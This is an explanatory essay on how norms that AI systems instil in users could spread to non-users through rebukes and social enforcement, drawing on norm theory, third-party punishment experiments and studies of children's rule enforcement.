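# Detecting AI influence that spreads through people enforcing norms on each other

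## What does it mean for AI influence to spread through norm enforcement?

Social norms are shared, mostly unwritten rules of behaviour, such as whether to queue, how loudly to talk on a train, and when to return a favour. People learn them largely by watching what others do and noticing what earns praise or disapproval. Chatbots, writing assistants and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to a good deal of everyday writing and advice, and researchers have begun to ask whether using them changes what people consider proper. If it does, the change could also reach people who don't use these systems, because someone who has picked up a new idea of good manners from a chatbot may well scold a colleague who has never used one.

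Direct influence is the change an AI system causes in the people who use it or see its output. Indirect influence is the change it causes in other people through the behaviour of those it influenced directly. Norm enforcement is one route for indirect influence, and it is hard to observe because the people affected may have had no contact with the system.

Suppose an online forum has 1,000 members, and 100 of them draft their posts with a writing assistant that treats unsourced posts as bad manners. After a while, some of these users start rebuking other members who post unsourced claims. Members who have never used the assistant see the rebukes, start citing their sources, and later rebuke others themselves. The assistant's logs contain no record of these members, because they cover only the 100 who use it.

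### Norms, conventions and enforcement

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) defines a social norm as a rule that members of a group prefer to follow on condition that they believe two things. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough other people in the group follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of them think people ought to follow it, and may sanction those who do not. People differ in how many followers they want to see before they join in, and they usually have only a rough idea of the real number.

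Psychologists make much the same distinction between descriptive norms, which are what people believe others do, and injunctive norms, which are what people believe others approve of. The two can differ, as when forum members all suspect that the regulars disapprove of unsourced posts but see plenty of such posts every day.

A convention is a shared way of doing something that people follow because it helps them coordinate, whether or not anyone thinks it morally right, so the empirical expectation alone is enough to sustain it. Bicchieri's example is greeting strangers. A population may settle on bowing, shaking hands or pressing the palms together, and a person who gets it wrong mostly embarrasses himself. Putting a post's topic in square brackets so that other forum members can search for it is also a convention, and nobody has much reason to break it. Naming a source is different because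 the writer does the work and readers get most of the benefit.

Bicchieri uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to show how a norm changes such situations. Suppose two members each decide whether to look up and cite a source. Without a norm, each does best by skipping the work while the other does it, second best if both do it, third best if neither does, and worst as the only one to do it. Each is better off skipping whatever the other does, so neither cites, although both would prefer that both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Once a norm exists and the members expect each other to keep it, the ranking changes. Citing together is now best, joint neglect comes second, and skipping while the other cites drops from first to third because sanctions follow. Two outcomes are now stable, one where everybody cites and one where nobody does. This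 matters for AI influence because a temporary push could move a group from one outcome to the other, and no single member would then gain by moving back.

Enforcement is anything people do to make others keep a norm, including praise, a raised eyebrow, a rebuke, exclusion or a fine. Not all compliance depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that people often keep to a norm even when nobody could catch them breaking it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines sanctions as words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, and holds that much of their effect is on people who merely hear about them. For example, 200 readers of a busy thread can learn from one sharp reply what the forum seems to expect, even if the reply's target never reads it.

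Philosophers disagree over whether people must privately support a rule before it counts as a norm. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses alongside Bicchieri's, require that a significant proportion of the group hold attitudes that favour the rule and that a significant proportion know this. Bicchieri does not require private support. She predicts that when people's own views conflict with what they think the group's view is, they will act on the perceived group view. If a forum's members cited sources only because they feared being told off, the forum would have a norm on Bicchieri's definition but might not have one on the other. Her definition is more useful for tracing AI influence because it includes cases where people change their behaviour without changing their views.

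### Four steps from the assistant to the norm

First, an AI system shifts some people's sense of what is proper. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, gives a small example. After the study, participants found it more acceptable than before for people to seek friendship from chatbots (an average rise of 0.47 on the study's measure) and to share intimate information with AI systems (0.74). Personalising the chatbot made no significant difference to either attitude, and participants with personalised versions endorsed asking chatbots for advice somewhat less than the control group did. The before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other influences on opinion over the same period.

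In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the term "norm leakage" for habits that people form with obliging AI systems, such as giving curt commands, and then carry over to other humans. They suggest that people often do this with little awareness. Most of the experiments they review capture short-term effects, and they leave open how long such effects last.

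Second, people whose sense of what is proper has shifted correct others. Forum users who only add sources to their own posts change what other members see, which nudges the descriptive norm. Users who rebuke others for leaving sources out also change what members believe the group approves of. They give up time and goodwill to respond to a breach that did them no particular harm. Experiments on third-party punishment have documented this willingness.

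Third, the corrected people comply and begin correcting others. If a member adds links just to be left alone, the influence ends with her. It spreads further only if she concludes that the forum expects everyone to give sources and starts correcting others too. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* holds that individuals cannot change a norm on their own, because its force comes from many people applying it in a similar way, and that how many people it takes is a question about tipping points. An AI system with many users may be better able to change a norm than a single member, because a hundred members who get the same hint from the same assistant all push in the same direction at about the same time.

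Fourth, the norm continues without the AI. Suppose the company withdraws the assistant, or a new version drops the hint about sources. Members still see sourced posts and still expect rebukes, and acting on those expectations keeps them true. This fits older laboratory work by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sherif reported in 1936 that once a norm has emerged in a group, it tends to guide members even when they are away from that group.

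The evidence is thinner for machines. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles. Steering assistance made the drivers less inclined to take turns giving way to each other, and the effect continued after the assistance ended. The effect was on the drivers themselves, not on anyone they went on to correct. Yasseri and colleagues argue that a habit that survives an encounter with a machine is not yet a social norm, which also needs shared expectations and reinforcement across many interactions. They consider it an open empirical question whether such habits spread through communities. No experiment appears to have followed an AI-induced change through all four steps.

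### Neither intent nor persuasion is necessary

This sequence can happen without anyone wanting the outcome. The assistant's dislike of unsourced posts might come from training text by careful writers, or from human raters who happened to prefer drafts with links, and the developer might regard the hint as a courtesy to users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes social norms in general as the unplanned result of people's interaction. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar route through families and friendships, beginning with routine and often benign use of AI. In its example, AI makes one relative more certain about political claims, that certainty makes it normal for the household to check claims less carefully, and the effect can reach people who do not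 use AI. The paper presents a conceptual framework, and the household is an illustration. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise predicts that people will feel the influence of other people's AI companions through their social networks.

Three researchers at Google DeepMind have put the two kinds of influence into equations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which each person holds certain values, V, and has an AI assistant with an estimate of those values, M. Random exploration and learning from the environment also move people's values in the model, but the two forces of interest are these:

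- change from the AI = α × (M − V)
- change from other people = w × (average V of the person's neighbours − V)

Here α and w set the strengths of the two forces. The assistant's estimate follows the user's values with a delay, so when those values change, the first force pulls them back towards where they were, even though the assistant has no agenda of its own. The second force then passes this effect on to the user's neighbours.

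The basic version assumes that everybody has an assistant. For a forum member without one, α would be zero, but the pull from neighbours would still apply. Suppose attitudes to sourcing are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, and a non-user and her ten neighbours all start at 0.2. If the writing assistant moves two of the neighbours to 0.8, the neighbours' average rises to 0.32, and with w at 0.1 the non-user moves up by 0.012 in one step. This shift is very small, but she moves again at the next step. The equations are assumptions about how people behave, not observations, and they leave out enforcement because neighbours in the model influence others only by example and never rebuke anybody.

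When a chatbot directly persuades someone that sources matter, her own opinion changes and the exchange leaves a record. The assistant could reach all 1,000 members this way only if they all used it. Enforcement can change the behaviour of the other 900 without anyone arguing the merits of sourcing with them, because they need only believe that the forum expects sources. A member who distrusts AI can ignore a chatbot's advice, but a rebuke from a fellow member carries the group's authority, and the person delivering it may not know where the rule came from.

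The 900 may not even agree with the rule. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members dislike a rule but obey it because they see everyone else obeying and infer that the others approve. This is called pluralistic ignorance. On a forum in that state, a poll of members' private opinions about sourcing might show no change even if hardly anyone dared to post without a link.

### Detection, attribution and audit

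People who worry about a case like the forum's may be asking whether the norm changed, whether the assistant changed it, or whether the change was acceptable. Each question requires different evidence.

Detecting this influence means establishing that a norm has changed. Counting posts that cite sources is a start, but it measures only behaviour. Under Bicchieri's definition, an investigator would also ask members what they think others do and expect, and try to find out whether they would keep citing sources if those beliefs changed. The wording of rebukes can also help. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, norms set standards of correctness that hold across situations, unlike a person's momentary preference. A rebuke such as "we don't post like that here" appeals to a standard, while a member who writes that she would like a link is expressing a preference.

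Attribution means establishing that the AI system caused the change, or some share of it. That requires estimating what the forum would have looked like without the assistant, and there are usually other possible causes. Perhaps a moderator posted new guidelines, or an embarrassing hoax made everyone more careful. Governments can also change informal norms. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when changes in formal rules sometimes led changes in community norms about social distancing. The same paper describes norm change as often self-reinforcing, since a norm tends to spread faster as it becomes more common. A small initial influence can therefore grow into a large shift, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how much the AI system contributed.

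An audit here means judging whether the influence was acceptable, which takes more than facts about cause and effect. Requiring sources may make the forum more reliable, but it may also drive off newcomers who write from experience and have nothing to link to. An auditor would want to know whether users realised that the assistant was promoting a rule, whether members ever had a chance to discuss it, and who is burdened by it. Whether the forum's norms changed, whether AI caused the change, and whether the influence was acceptable are separate questions. A forum may change its norms for reasons unrelated to AI. An assistant may press a rule on users who never take it up, and an audit of the product could still fairly examine that. A developer could also admit to having caused a new norm and still face the complaint that nobody on the forum had asked for it.

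## Why do people punish rule-breaking that does not harm them?

A forum member who rebukes a stranger for an unsourced post gains nothing obvious and risks an angry reply. If people seldom did this, the manners that users pick up from a writing assistant would hardly spread to anyone else. Experimental economists have measured how often people punish strangers. They give participants real money and let them spend some of it on punishment.

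### Onlookers pay to punish, and victims pay more

Much of the later work builds on the experiments in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004). The participants were students in Zurich who played anonymously on computers. In the first experiment, 66 students formed groups of three. One player, called the dictator, received 100 points and could pass 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of them to a second player, who had none. A third player, the onlooker, had 50 points and could spend them to punish the dictator. For each point spent, the dictator lost 3. Before learning the dictator's choice, onlookers stated how many points they would spend in response to each possible transfer. Each group played only once, so onlookers had no future dealings with the dictator to consider.

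Almost two-thirds of onlookers spent points to punish dictators who gave less than half, which someone who cared only about money would never have done. They punished more the less the dictator gave. For every 10 points a dictator's gift fell short of an even split, onlookers spent about 2.8 points, which took 8.4 from the dictator. A dictator who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and finished with 58, slightly more than the 50 kept by one who shared equally. Dictators gave 24.5 points on average, which Fehr and Fischbacher consider close to what dictators give when nobody can punish them.

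Their second experiment replaced the dictator game with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players with 10 points each chose whether to keep them or send them all to the other player, and the experimenters tripled whatever a player sent. If both sent their points, each finished with 30. If only one did, the player who kept his points finished with 40 and the other with nothing. About 46% of onlookers paid to punish a player who kept his points when his partner had sent theirs, but only 21% punished players when both had kept their points. Onlookers evidently judged keeping the points more harshly when the partner had sent theirs.

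In further experiments, Fehr and Fischbacher compared onlookers with the people a violation had actually hurt. When participants could punish their own partner for defecting, 67% did so, and participants spent 8.4 points on average. When they could punish only a defector in another group who had exploited a cooperator, 59% did, and average spending fell to 3.1 points. A defector gained 10 points by defecting. He lost about 25 if his partner could punish him and about 9 if a single onlooker could, so he still came out slightly ahead when there was only one onlooker. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that it takes more than one onlooker to enforce the norm, and they expect that real violations often have several. On the forum, a member can ignore one rebuke more easily than ten, and an assistant with 100 users could lead ten of them to object to the same thing.

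### What the audience learns

A sanction also affects people who witness it. In *The source of punishment matters*, Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) tested whether this effect depends on who punishes. In their first experiment, 122 students at Zhejiang University in China read about a player in a dictator game who had given the recipient 20 of 100 points. They then read a message to him: "You are selfish. You shouldn't think only of yourself." Half believed the recipient had written it, and half believed an uninvolved third player had. About ten minutes later, they estimated what other students would give in such a game and what those students thought a person should give. They then played the game themselves, anonymously and with no threat of punishment.

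Students who had read the rebuke as coming from an onlooker expected others to give 29 points on average, compared with 26 in the other group, and gave 37 points themselves, compared with 31. The second experiment used 120 students and lottery tickets. Instead of reading a message, students learned either that most recipients or that most onlookers had paid to punish an unfair split. The table shows the advantage of onlookers over victims as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

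| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What students believed others give | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| What students believed others approve of | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| What students gave themselves | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Both groups saw someone punish the selfish act, so the figures measure only how much more an onlooker's punishment conveys than a victim's. Without a group in which the act went unpunished, the experiments can't show the overall effect of punishment. The samples were also small, and the plausible range for each effect is from just above zero to about 0.8.

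The students' beliefs about what others do predicted how much they gave, but their beliefs about what others approve of, which shifted too, did not predict giving in either experiment. This is a little surprising, since a rebuke expresses disapproval and contains no statistics about how people behave. Chen and colleagues suggest that approval may matter more when people act in public, which their participants did not. Forum members post in public, so a rebuke there might work through both kinds of belief.

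Chen and colleagues attribute the onlooker's advantage to motive, since an onlooker's anger looks like a judgement on the act, while a victim may simply want revenge. If so, the effect should weaken once onlookers have something to gain. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports that paying third parties to punish reduced cooperation, even before anyone had been punished, and changed participants' perceptions of the norm. Recipients still tended to choose games with paid punishers, even though this cut their expected earnings by nearly 20%. An unpaid forum member may therefore promote the sourcing rule more convincingly than the company that sells the assistant.

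### Punishers copy and police each other

People adjust how much they punish in response to how much others punish. Fabbri and Carbonara (2017), in *Social influence on third-party punishment*, asked participants in Bologna how much of their 30 tokens they would spend on punishing a dictator who took money from another player. Some participants then saw the average amount spent in their session, while a control group saw only the average of the participants' days of birth, and everyone chose again. The control group was needed because people who start with an extreme answer may move towards the middle anyway.

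Seeing the others' average made participants 17.5 percentage points more likely to move towards it. For each token that separated them from the average, they moved about 0.21 of a token closer than the control group did. Another group also knew that five participants would see their second choice and send them a smiling or frowning face, but this made no detectable difference. Participants may have wanted to find the right amount more than they wanted approval, although a frowning face from a stranger is a mild penalty. Among participants who punished at all, seeing the average had a stronger effect towards heavier punishment than towards lighter punishment, even though punishing more left them with less money.

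*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), a study of people in Quebec, found that participants learn from others when punishment is appropriate. Before seeing any figures, participants guessed that others punished about 40% more than they really did. Forum members could easily make the same mistake, because they see every rebuke but none of the readers who let the post pass.

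Onlookers may also punish people for how they punish, or for failing to punish, which researchers call higher-order punishment. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) studied this in *Collective Sanction Enforcement* with 516 participants at universities in Newcastle, UK, and Sonipat, India. Two players faced a prisoner's dilemma that gave each of them 72 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 88 and left the partner with 24. Each onlooker had 60 points and could spend 1 to deduct 3 from a player. Some groups had one onlooker and others had three. In some of the groups with three, the onlookers could also deduct points from each other after seeing how the others punished.

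In the UK, 83% of lone onlookers punished a defector who had exploited a cooperator. Onlookers punished less often and less heavily when two others were present, perhaps hoping that somebody else would pay. When they could also punish each other, the rate was 74%, not significantly different from that of lone onlookers. Onlookers fined a fellow onlooker who had been more lenient towards such a defector than they had in 55% of cases. They also fined those who had punished cooperators in a little under half of cases. Indian onlookers fined more lenient onlookers about as readily, in 61% of cases, but punishing a cooperator did not stand out as a reason for a fine. They were also less inclined to punish in the first place, and only 37% of lone onlookers punished an exploiter.

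The difference affected whether cooperating or defecting earned more. With higher-order punishment available, a British player whose partner cooperated could expect 64 points for cooperating and 58 for defecting. In India the figures were 64 and 72, so defecting still earned more. Kamei and colleagues link the contrast to stronger traditions of extended kinship in India, which other research associates with weaker third-party punishment, but acknowledge that they lack direct evidence. Higher-order punishment did not make the British players more cooperative. When it was available, 63% cooperated, against 67% in groups with a single onlooker, and the difference was not significant. The players had only one round, so they could not learn from experience that cooperation had become the better choice.

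Higher-order punishment could lead people to enforce a norm they don't care about. A forum member who doesn't care about sources may still start objecting to unsourced posts if other members criticise her for letting them stand.

### Fairness, reputation or self-interest

Fehr and Fischbacher see their results as support for what they and others call strong reciprocity, a willingness to pay to punish norm violations with no prospect of gain. Their games were anonymous and one-off, which made strategic motives unlikely. Participants' reports of anger fit this interpretation, although the researchers warn that people may misjudge what they would feel.

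Onlookers' motives are less clear. They may dislike seeing others earn more than they do, which would explain why they punish greedy dictators but not why a fifth of onlookers in the Zurich prisoner's dilemma punished players who had both defected. Each of those players had 25 points at that stage and the onlooker had 40, so punishing them widened a gap in the onlooker's favour. Kamei and colleagues likewise find that a wish to conform to the prevailing punishment norm explains their British results better than a dislike of inequality does.

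Others think that punishers benefit in the long run. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) model people who differ in how much they gain from being trustworthy. Those who gain the most also lose less on balance by punishing, so a willingness to punish helps others decide whom to trust. Their experiments support part of this, since third parties who punished selfishness behaved more cooperatively than those who did not. Helping the victim was an even stronger signal. In *Looking under the hood of third-party punishment reveals design for personal benefit*, Krasnow and colleagues (2016) favour a more self-interested explanation, that punishing on a stranger's behalf shows others that the punisher would retaliate if they mistreated her.

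People may punish rule-breakers partly to protect or improve their own reputation. In an experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, cited by Fabbri and Carbonara, participants punished more when observers were present. Participants in anonymous games have nobody to impress, but they may punish out of habits formed in daily life, where somebody is usually watching. Reputation probably explains some third-party punishment, but we cannot tell from the anonymous experiments whether it explains all of it.

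The dominant motive would affect which AI-induced rules spread. If a concern for fairness drives enforcement, people will mostly defend rules whose violation seems unfair to somebody, and leaving a link out of a forum post may not seem unfair to anyone. People who punish to improve their reputation could enforce any rule that makes them look good to their audience, including one they picked up from a chatbot. The laboratory games used familiar norms of sharing and cooperation, so they offer little guidance on newly acquired rules of etiquette.

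### Do laboratory games exaggerate?

Critics doubt that people punish strangers as often in ordinary life as they do in these experiments. Participants in the games have money to spend and few other ways to respond, and their targets usually cannot retaliate. Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems*, reviewed 28 studies that compared punishment in different societies. In one set of experiments, at least some uninvolved observers in each of 15 populations punished unfairness. Children in a range of societies also intervene against rule-breakers. Yet detailed case studies describe several societies where third-party punishment is rare or absent, and Molho and colleagues report that researchers still debate how much punishment contributes to norm enforcement outside the laboratory.

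An experiment that offers few responses can underestimate how many people want to respond to rule-breaking, or overestimate how many want to punish it. In the Quebec study, participants could only punish or do nothing, and according to its discussion, some who did nothing might have preferred a milder response, such as asking politely. Someone who would rather compensate the victim may punish in a game that offers no other way to object.

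This criticism applies mainly to costly punishment. Writing "source?" under a post takes a few seconds, and Chen and colleagues' first experiment found its effects using only a verbal reproach. People may therefore rebuke each other much more often than they would pay to fine each other, and the percentages from Zurich and Newcastle are poor estimates of how many forum members would speak up.

### When punishment helps and when it backfires

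*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports one of the largest single experiments on punishment, with 7,100 participants. Each player decides how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally. If four players share a fund that the experimenters double, each coin contributed becomes two, and every player gets half a coin back. The group gains one coin but the contributor loses half a coin, so each player is better off letting the others contribute. The punishers are fellow players, whom this free-riding harms, so the results concern peer punishment and apply to onlookers only by analogy.

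Earlier experiments mostly varied one or two features of the game at a time. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 together, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of punishment and whether players could chat. They ran 360 conditions in matched pairs, and the two games in each pair differed only in whether players could punish.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money but lowered average earnings, because fines cost both the punisher and the target. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. The effect varied widely with the rules of the game. In the most favourable group of conditions,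 earnings rose from 0.56 to 0.80 (43%), and in the least favourable they fell from 0.78 to 0.44 (44%). The researchers then tested 20 new pairs of conditions, repeating each several times, and found effects ranging from a 44% loss to a 29% gain.

Whether players could talk to each other was the most useful feature for predicting the outcome, roughly three times as important as any other. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate. The researchers suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and keeps punishment from becoming arbitrary or vengeful. The size of a fine relative to what the punisher paid to impose it hardly helped the prediction. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast results for the new conditions. Neither group's average forecast was much better than assuming the same typical result for every condition,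 and no individual beat the researchers' statistical model.

These findings rule out the general claim that enforcement makes a group better off, and they weaken the claim that it reliably sustains norms. Punishment did increase contributions on average, but only by seven percentage points from an already high level, and the games did not test whether people would keep contributing once the threat of punishment was gone. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, cautions in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that these games are far removed from real settings such as vaccination or recycling. Forum members can talk to each other, which was a favourable condition in the experiments, but they can also quarrel, retaliate or leave. A surge in rebukes would be evidence that some members were trying to enforce a rule,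 but an investigator would still have to check whether others had begun to follow it.

### A rebuke does not reveal where the rule came from

Molho and colleagues note that people can use punishment to uphold any norm, whether or not it benefits the group. People can also use it to uphold a norm of any origin. *What people learn from punishment* (2025) found that when an authority punishes someone, observers draw inferences about how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority. Observers who believed that the authority cared about justice could learn from the punishment that the act was wrong. Those who already had a view of the act could judge from the punishment's severity whether the authority was being fair, but neither inference concerns where the authority got the rule.

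Suppose a newcomer to the forum sees a member tell someone that "we don't post like that here". The member may have picked up the rule from the writing assistant or from another member, or may be a retired librarian who has insisted on sources for thirty years. The newcomer learns the same rule in each case, and if she later corrects someone else, she will pass it on without any information about its source.

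## How readily do children turn what they see into rules for others?

People sometimes learn a rule because somebody states it, as when a newcomer reads "we don't post like that here", but they also work out unstated rules by watching what others do. Developmental psychologists study this in young children, partly because they can invent a game whose rules no child already knows. The adult punishment experiments used familiar norms, but a rule that originated with an AI system might be as new to the people who pick it up as an invented game is to a child.

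### Correcting a puppet

Children copy adults from around their first birthday, but copying does not prove that a child sees a right and a wrong way to do something, since she may just like the action. To find stronger evidence, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught children a game, had a hand puppet called Max play it differently, and recorded whether the children objected.

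In one game, an experimenter showed the child how to "dax" by pushing a building block across a foam board with a stick until it dropped into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. Max then announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, the experimenter presented pushing and tipping as equally good options, and Max said only that he would show the child something. Max tipped the board in both versions, so children who simply disliked tipping would have objected equally in each.

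The researchers classified objections by their wording. "No! It does not go like this!" is a normative protest, because it appeals to how people should play the game. "Take the stick!" is an imperative protest, which is weaker evidence because the child may only be trying to get her own way.

Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping was a mistake than when it was not. Two-year-olds' reactions differed between the versions only when the researchers also counted imperative protests. In another experiment, all the children learned a game with blocks, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. Three-year-olds often objected if Max had said he was joining the game, but rarely if he had said he would rather build. They evidently understood that the rule applied only to people who were playing.

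Children who had helped Max with practical mistakes during the warm-up tended to protest more later, and the researchers suspect that some quiet children noticed the mistakes but were too shy to speak. The number of protests therefore probably underestimates how many children recognised a rule.

### One confident action can be enough

In the first daxing experiment, the experimenter named the game and marked one move as a mistake, which strongly hinted to the children that it had rules. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed these hints in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. They had 64 three-year-olds watch an adult who did something with unfamiliar objects but didn't name a game or call anything right or wrong.

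The adult either addressed the child by name and made eye contact, or sat at a separate table, apparently busy with his own work. He also either handled the objects as if he knew them well, or looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action on the spot. The action was the same in every condition. Max then did something else with the objects. Each child went through four such tasks, and the table shows how many of the 16 children in each condition protested at least once.

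| | Adult seemed to know the action | Adult seemed to invent it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 | 9 |
| Adult ignored the child | 14 | 8 |

On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know what he was doing and in 1.13 when he seemed puzzled and appeared to be making it up. Whether he addressed them made practically no difference. Children also copied the confident adult more often, so they might have been defending only what they had just done. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues looked only at tasks in which children had fully copied the action. Children still protested in 70% of these tasks after watching the confident adult, compared with 42% after watching the puzzled one.

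Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello (2016) reported that three-year-olds inferred a rule from a single action that nobody had presented as a rule, and enforced it on others. They called this tendency "promiscuous normativity". About half the children objected at least once even when the adult seemed to be improvising. *Is the majority always right?* (Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan, 2023) cites this work as evidence that children will enforce an action that an adult has obviously just made up with objects from a trash bag.

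Someone can therefore start a rule without stating it or meaning to. On the forum, a member might add links to her posts because the writing assistant suggests them. Even if she never rebukes anyone, a reader could conclude that posts ought to have links and start telling others so. Adults are presumably slower than three-year-olds to draw this conclusion, but they make a similar inference when many people behave alike.

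### Common behaviour looks like correct behaviour

Hardecker and colleagues tested whether children treat a majority's behaviour as a rule. They showed 180 four- and five-year-olds videos of other children dropping balls into a box with three coloured tubes. One group saw three children in a row use the same tube. A second group saw this and also a fourth child who put three balls into a different tube. A control group saw only two children, who chose different tubes. Three puppets then each used a different tube.

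Children who had seen a unanimous majority mostly copied it and protested when a puppet chose another tube. Children who had seen a majority and a single dissenter were less likely to do either. The experimenter had promised a surprise for playing correctly, which may have led children to look for a right answer. But all three groups heard the same promise, so it cannot explain why children behaved differently after seeing a dissenter.

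Cecilia Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) reviews evidence that older children and adults also confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with remarks such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to find questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, more justifiable the more common they thought it was. The European result is only a correlation, and people who approve of dodging taxes may prefer to believe that everyone does it.

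An AI system that leads many people to act alike could therefore make them think there is a rule. They may be less likely to think so if they see more people acting differently. The forum has 900 members who don't use the assistant, and as long as most of them post without links, a newcomer sees many posts that don't fit the pattern. She would be more likely to infer a rule in a part of the forum where nearly everyone who posts uses the assistant.

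### Children also take rules from each other

Children might enforce what adults do because they are used to obeying adults. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, tested whether children also follow a norm when another child states it. They invited 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child first picked an item, such as a donut. On what looked like a live video call, an adult or a six-year-old then recommended something less appealing, such as a vegetable. The speaker presented this either as a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") or as a personal preference for that day.

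Each child heard two recommendations of each kind. On average, children gave up their own choice in 28% of cases for a norm and just under 19% for a preference. The advantage of norms did not differ detectably between the adult and the six-year-old. When a puppet later ignored the recommendations, children protested only 6% of the time. Many children who follow a norm evidently do nothing when somebody else ignores it, so influence that spreads through enforcement would stop with them.

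Children sometimes readily enforce rules that have no authority behind them. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) asked 128 five-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy, then had a new puppet play with it the "wrong" way. The children protested about as often whether they had invented the game with others or alone. A separate group of 64 three-year-olds also defended their own inventions, though less often. Asking for "a game with rules" instead of "a way to play" made no apparent difference. If children impose rules they made up themselves on others, they might do the same with habits they picked up from a machine.

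But children do not apply every rule to everyone. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) describes an experiment in which three-year-olds objected to anyone who destroyed another person's property, but enforced the rules of a simple game only on members of their own group. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children in middle childhood quickly worked out how people behaved in a new setting and adjusted their own behaviour, but only in that setting. A child could likewise conclude that a chatbot's rules apply only to chatbots.

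### Does protest show that children understand norms?

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much the puppet experiments can tell us about early normative understanding. A child who says "it doesn't go like this" may think Max has broken a rule that binds every player, or she may only be surprised and repeating a phrase she has often heard from adults. Heyes argues that young children's enforcement relies on general learning processes that humans share with many animals, and that children gradually develop the ability to think explicitly about what is allowed or forbidden, largely through what other people say.

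This dispute matters less for the spread of a norm than for child psychology, because a correction can change the recipient's behaviour whether or not the child giving it has a concept of norms. It would matter more for predicting which rules children will carry into new situations, since a child who is merely surprised by an unusual move has little reason to correct it elsewhere.

Studies suggest that children enforce rules on real people as well as on puppets. Hardecker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference in how often children protested against puppets, other children and adults. Kanngiesser and colleagues studied children aged five to eight in eight populations and found that they corrected real peers who broke the rules of a game about sorting blocks by colour or shape. Children in small-scale societies mostly said things like "no", while those in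 large-scale societies were about as likely to mention the rule as to say something like "no". These results make it more plausible that children enforce arbitrary rules in ordinary life, although the researchers had set up the games and supplied the rules.

### Children will pay to punish selfishness

A child gives up very little by telling a puppet that it is wrong. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether children would give something up to punish unfair sharing in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*. The 535 participants were aged 5 to 15 and came from Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the USA and Vanuatu. They heard about two absent children, one of whom had either split six treats equally between them or kept all six. The participant could accept this division or cancel it, which left both absent children with nothing.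 Some participants had to give up one of their own treats to cancel a division, while others could cancel it without giving anything up.

In all six countries, children cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones. The researchers' statistical model implies that the odds of cancelling (the chance of cancelling divided by the chance of not cancelling) were about six times as high for a selfish division, with ratios from just under two in Uganda to about fifty in Canada. The children were not simply helping a victim, because the other absent child got no treats whether or not they cancelled a selfish division. The comparison probably overstates how much they wanted to punish selfishness, though, because cancelling an equal division took three treats from a child who had done nothing wrong, which gave participants an extra reason not to cancel it.

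Having to give something up made children in Canada and the USA less willing to cancel divisions. It had no clear effect in India, Peru or Vanuatu, and it made children in Uganda more inclined to punish selfishness. Older children distinguished more sharply than younger ones between selfish and equal divisions in Canada, India, Peru and the USA, but less sharply in Vanuatu, where children at the two test sites behaved very differently. A willingness to punish selfishness therefore appears early in all six countries, but how it develops depends a good deal on where a child grows up.

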